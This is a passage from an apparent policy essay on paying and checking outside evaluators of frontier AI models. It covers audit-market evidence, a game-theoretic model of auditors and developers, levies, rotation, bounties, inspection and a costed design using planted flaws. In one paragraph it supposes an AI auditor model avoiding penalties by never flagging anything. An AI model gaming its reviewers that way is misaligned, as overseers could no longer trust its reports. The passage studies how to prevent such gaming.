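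Each rule probably also needs the others to work. If a plant could still choose its auditor, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would skip measurements. And a well-paid auditor whose work nobody checked could take the fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe.

AI evaluation lacks a good equivalent of the repeat readings, in which the auditors and the colleges measured the same chemicals in the same places with the same technology. No instrument can measure whether a model would deceive its users, and two honest teams may disagree. Learning how a frontier developer works also takes much longer than a day's visit to a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they have to learn a lot about each client.

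Bonuses for accuracy give evaluators little reason to test thoroughly when serious flaws are rare. In the running example, 10% of models have one. An evaluator that does no testing and calls every model safe is right 90% of the time, while one that runs the thorough test is right 95% of the time. A $100,000 bonus for each correct report would therefore pay the thorough evaluator only $5,000 more on average, far less than the test costs.

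*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) finds a similar problem with paying people who use AI to label data. As the AI gets more accurate, pay based on accuracy stops rewarding human effort. The paper proposes a "sentinel-auditing" payment that guarantees some effort at a finite cost, however accurate the AI is.

The Gujarat finding that seems most likely to carry over to AI evaluation is that the same audit firm can report differently when someone other than the company it audits chooses it, pays it and checks its work.

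### A game between auditors and AI companies

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show how rewarding an evaluator for each unsafe developer it catches can fail to encourage rigour.

The game has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies, and a government that cannot tell good auditors from poor ones in advance. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money before any government payment. A poor auditor catches no unsafe companies and breaks even.

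The companies see how good their auditor is and then compete in pairs to be first with a new AI capability. Each can develop safely always, never, or only when its auditor is good. In the main example, skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. With poor auditors, two safe companies earn 49 each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns −1, so companies tend to end up skipping safety work.

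A good auditor slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. Being safe is then the better choice for a company, whatever its rival does. Against an unsafe rival, for example, it earns 39 by being safe and about 25 by being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. With a bounty, which they call an adversarial incentive, an auditor gets 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. With a forfeitable fee, which they call a vigilant incentive, the auditor gets 1.2 whether or not it catches one, but must return the fee if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. The table shows the auditor's average profit.

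| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Forfeitable fee, good auditor | Forfeitable fee, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, an auditor is always better off doing poor work. A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. With a bounty of 2, a good auditor would make 0.2 while companies were unsafe, but the companies would respond by becoming safe. The auditor would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1. Once it stopped investing in quality, the companies could go back to being unsafe.

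The forfeitable fee rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies adapt to their auditor, a good auditor keeps the fee and a poor one loses it. The fee must exceed the profit gap between good and poor auditors divided by 1 − d², where d is a poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the example, the gap is 1 and d is 0, so any fee above 1 is enough. If poor auditors caught half of unsafe companies, the fee would need to exceed 1.33.

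Even with the fee, some auditors still do poor work. If companies come to behave safely out of habit, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so audit quality falls until unsafe behaviour returns. The fee also works less well with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because fewer than ten companies develop frontier AI. A very large fee can sustain strict auditing where the risk is low, which slows useful work for little benefit.

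The scheme also needs a government that can discover what auditors missed. *Both eyes open* assumes that the government monitors AI companies and incidents itself. If the government can't do this, an auditor keeps its fee even when its work is poor.

Bova and colleagues admit that auditors might not want to take part. If the units are millions of dollars, a good auditor with safe clients makes $0.2 million per company, but one forfeited fee would wipe out the profit from six companies. The model assumes that auditors have no other paid work, but real evaluators could sell tests to businesses without risking their fee. A government would have to pay auditors more, or take back the fee only when a competent evaluator should have found the flaw.

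### Eight ways to change the incentives

The game leaves open where the money comes from and who checks the auditors. The table compares eight arrangements, which a government could combine.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it rewards | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | All developers, by law | Nothing by itself, but it separates pay from findings | Developers lobby to cut it after harsh reports |
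| Pooled fund | Developers, insurers, customers or donors | Whatever the fund's managers value | Large contributors threaten to leave |
| Assigned evaluators | Usually a levy or pool | Candour, since the developer can't replace the evaluator | The developer offers a job or invents a conflict of interest |
| Rotation | Whoever paid before | Candour towards the end of a term | Evaluators act leniently to attract the next client |
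| Repeat evaluation | A pool or regulator | Finding what another team would find | The teams collude |
| Bounty | Developer or government | Discovering flaws | Hunters exaggerate or split one flaw into several reports |
| Prize for a new test | Donor or government | Better methods | Entrants tailor a test to the judges' examples |
| Inspection of evaluators | Companies or evaluators, through fees | Careful, well-documented work | Evaluators tidy up the files they expect inspectors to read |

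### Levies and pooled funds

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the company-pays model, including payment by insurers, by large customers in high-stakes sectors, from a fund run by a regulator, and through an industry levy. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want to see progress towards one by the end of 2026.

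A levy would not persuade a reluctant developer to accept an evaluation. In the running example, even if the levy covered all fees and staff time, delay and expected bad press would still cost the developer $7 million, while the evaluation would bring it a gain of $5 million. A levy therefore needs a law that also makes the evaluation compulsory.

A voluntary pool can leave evaluators nearly as dependent on developers as before. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. If five developers contributed equally to a pool, each would provide 20% of its funding. A developer that disliked a report could stop contributing, and the pool's managers would know this when they chose evaluators. A compulsory levy fixed for several years would protect evaluators better.

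### Assignment and rotation

In the earlier example of a lenient evaluator, an adverse report cost the evaluator $5.4 million in expected future fees. If someone other than the developer assigned evaluators and ignored how favourable their reports were, that loss would disappear and honest reporting would become more profitable. But the evaluator might still hope for a job at the developer, and the developer could still hinder the evaluation by delaying access.

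Governments already use inspectors who are not paid by the companies they inspect. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems, contrasts public inspections of nursing homes with private testing of children's toys. Public agencies are often short of staff, so they tend to inspect in response to complaints or signs of risk, which for AI could mean inspecting after the harm has occurred.

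Rotation leaves the company-pays model in place but limits what an evaluator can gain by pleasing a client. With a three-year limit, the evaluator in the example would have at most two more years of fees to protect, worth $3.4 million instead of $18 million. An adverse report in the first year would cost it about $1.03 million, almost the same as the $1 million it could expect to lose by being lenient. In the second year, an adverse report would cost only $0.54 million, so the evaluator could expect to lose less by reporting honestly than by being lenient.

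Gujarat's old rules already limited auditors to three years with the same client, yet false reports were common. A lenient auditor that lost one client could find another that had heard of its leniency. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but legislators did not require it. Rotation is also expensive in AI, because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer works.

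### Repeat evaluation

A second team can deter leniency by repeating some evaluations, which makes leniency more likely to be exposed. The evaluator in the earlier example had a 5% chance of exposure, and honesty became profitable only at 27%. If a second team repeated 20% of evaluations and always uncovered leniency, the chance would rise to 24%. If the team found the hidden flaw only half the time, as the thorough test does, the chance would be 14.5%, and the team would have to repeat about 46% of evaluations to reach 27%.

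If a second team finds a flaw that the first team missed, that doesn't prove the first team was lenient. The second team would find a missed flaw in 2.5% of models if the first team had been honest and thorough, and in 5% if it had done nothing. It would take hundreds of repeat evaluations to distinguish these cases by results alone, and both teams may miss the same kinds of flaws.

The second team should recheck favourable reports as well as adverse ones. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a similar rule for training AI models that audit other models. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the answers it doesn't flag, and the auditor loses points for errors it misses. Without the random sample, the auditor could avoid penalties by never flagging anything.

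Planted flaws, described earlier as a way to test licensed verifiers, give a clearer result because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theory that recommends a similar test, in which a principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. They did not need to change anything themselves because pollution already varies.

### Bounties and prizes

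Bounties have worked well in ordinary software security, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes keep finding flaws and cost about as much as a few extra engineers. Companies offer bounties because they want to fix the flaws, and nobody punishes them when someone finds one. If regulators penalised companies over bounty reports, the companies would have reason to adapt, as they do in the game.

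Bounties are therefore better as an extra source of findings than as an evaluator's main income. In the game, auditing still worked when bounties made up 10% of the government's payments, but collapsed at 20%. A government could pay bounties to outsiders for flaws the assigned evaluator had missed. It would have to exclude the evaluator's staff and friends, or someone might leave a flaw out of the report and collect the bounty later.

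Prizes can pay for tests that anyone may copy, such as the one in the earlier example that costs $3 million to build. If only one team competed, a donor could get the test built by offering slightly more than $3 million. If four equally good teams competed, each would have a one-in-four chance of winning, so the prize would have to be $12 million for them to cover their costs on average. That is more than the $10 million the test is worth to its users. Giving small grants for several early designs and then fully funding the best one would waste less money.

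A winning test may also stop working once developers have trained for it. The donor could withhold part of the prize and pay it a year later if the test still finds planted flaws in new models.

### Inspecting the evaluators

In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial auditors. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that sets standards, examines a sample of each firm's audits, and can fine or ban auditors. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, but public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

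Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Inspectors could help most by catching evaluators who soften their reports. They could compare an evaluator's private notes with its public report and ask why a worrying result was left out. They would have more trouble spotting a test that the evaluator never tried, unless a standard required that test.

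Inspection depends on keeping the sample secret. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because some of its staff, including people who had come from the PCAOB, had obtained leaked lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and then revised the paperwork for those audits. AI evaluation has far fewer experts than accounting, so people would probably move between inspection bodies and evaluators even more often.

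### A worked design

Suppose five frontier developers have combined sales of $100 billion a year and release 20 major models between them. A law requires an outside evaluation of each model and imposes a levy of 0.06% of sales, which raises $60 million a year for an independent board.

| Use of the money | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 20 evaluations at $1.3 million each | $26 million |
| Five repeat evaluations | $6.5 million |
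| Models with planted flaws | $7.5 million |
| Bounties for outsiders | $5 million |
| Grants and prizes for new tests | $10 million |
| Inspectors | $5 million |

The board randomly assigns each developer an evaluator from a list of qualified candidates for a three-year term. A developer can object only by showing a conflict of interest or a security problem. During the term, evaluators can't do other work for developers or discuss employment with them. If a developer withholds evidence without a good reason, the evaluator has to count that against the developer, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

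The evaluator gets $0.5 million when it delivers its report and the other $0.8 million a year later. In between, the board gives it models containing 20 planted flaws without saying which models they are. The evaluator receives the delayed payment if it finds at least eight, and can try again with 20 new flaws if it fails. It also loses the delayed payment if inspectors or the second team show that it hid a finding or skipped a required test, but it loses nothing for an honest miss.

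Suppose a thorough test costs the evaluator $1 million and finds half of the flaws, while a quick check costs $0.5 million and finds a fifth. With a flat fee of $1.3 million, the evaluator would make a profit of $0.3 million from the thorough test and $0.8 million from the quick check. Under the board's rules, an evaluator who runs the thorough test passes about 98% of the time, and one who runs the quick check passes about 6% of the time. The evaluator's average profit is then about $0.29 million from the thorough test and $0.05 million from the quick check.

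The second chance makes the scheme more attractive to honest evaluators. Without it, about 13% of them would lose $0.8 million per evaluation through bad luck. If each thorough test averts $50 million of harm on average, as in the running example, the 20 tests avert $1 billion a year, far more than the $60 million levy plus the $120 million cost of delays.

The board has to be independent of the developers as well as the evaluators. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) warns that penalties based on how an AI system later performs can fail if the company under evaluation controls how others judge the outcome. A developer that could decide which missed flaws counted would have a similar advantage.

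The board can plant only flaws it already understands, which is the design's weakest point. Suppose half of all serious flaws are of kinds that nobody yet knows how to plant. An evaluator could ignore these, find half of the rest and still pass as often as before. It would then find only a quarter of all serious flaws, and each test would avert $25 million of harm instead of $50 million. The board could set aside part of each fee for open-ended investigation, but it would struggle to distinguish a team that had searched well and found nothing from one that had barely looked.
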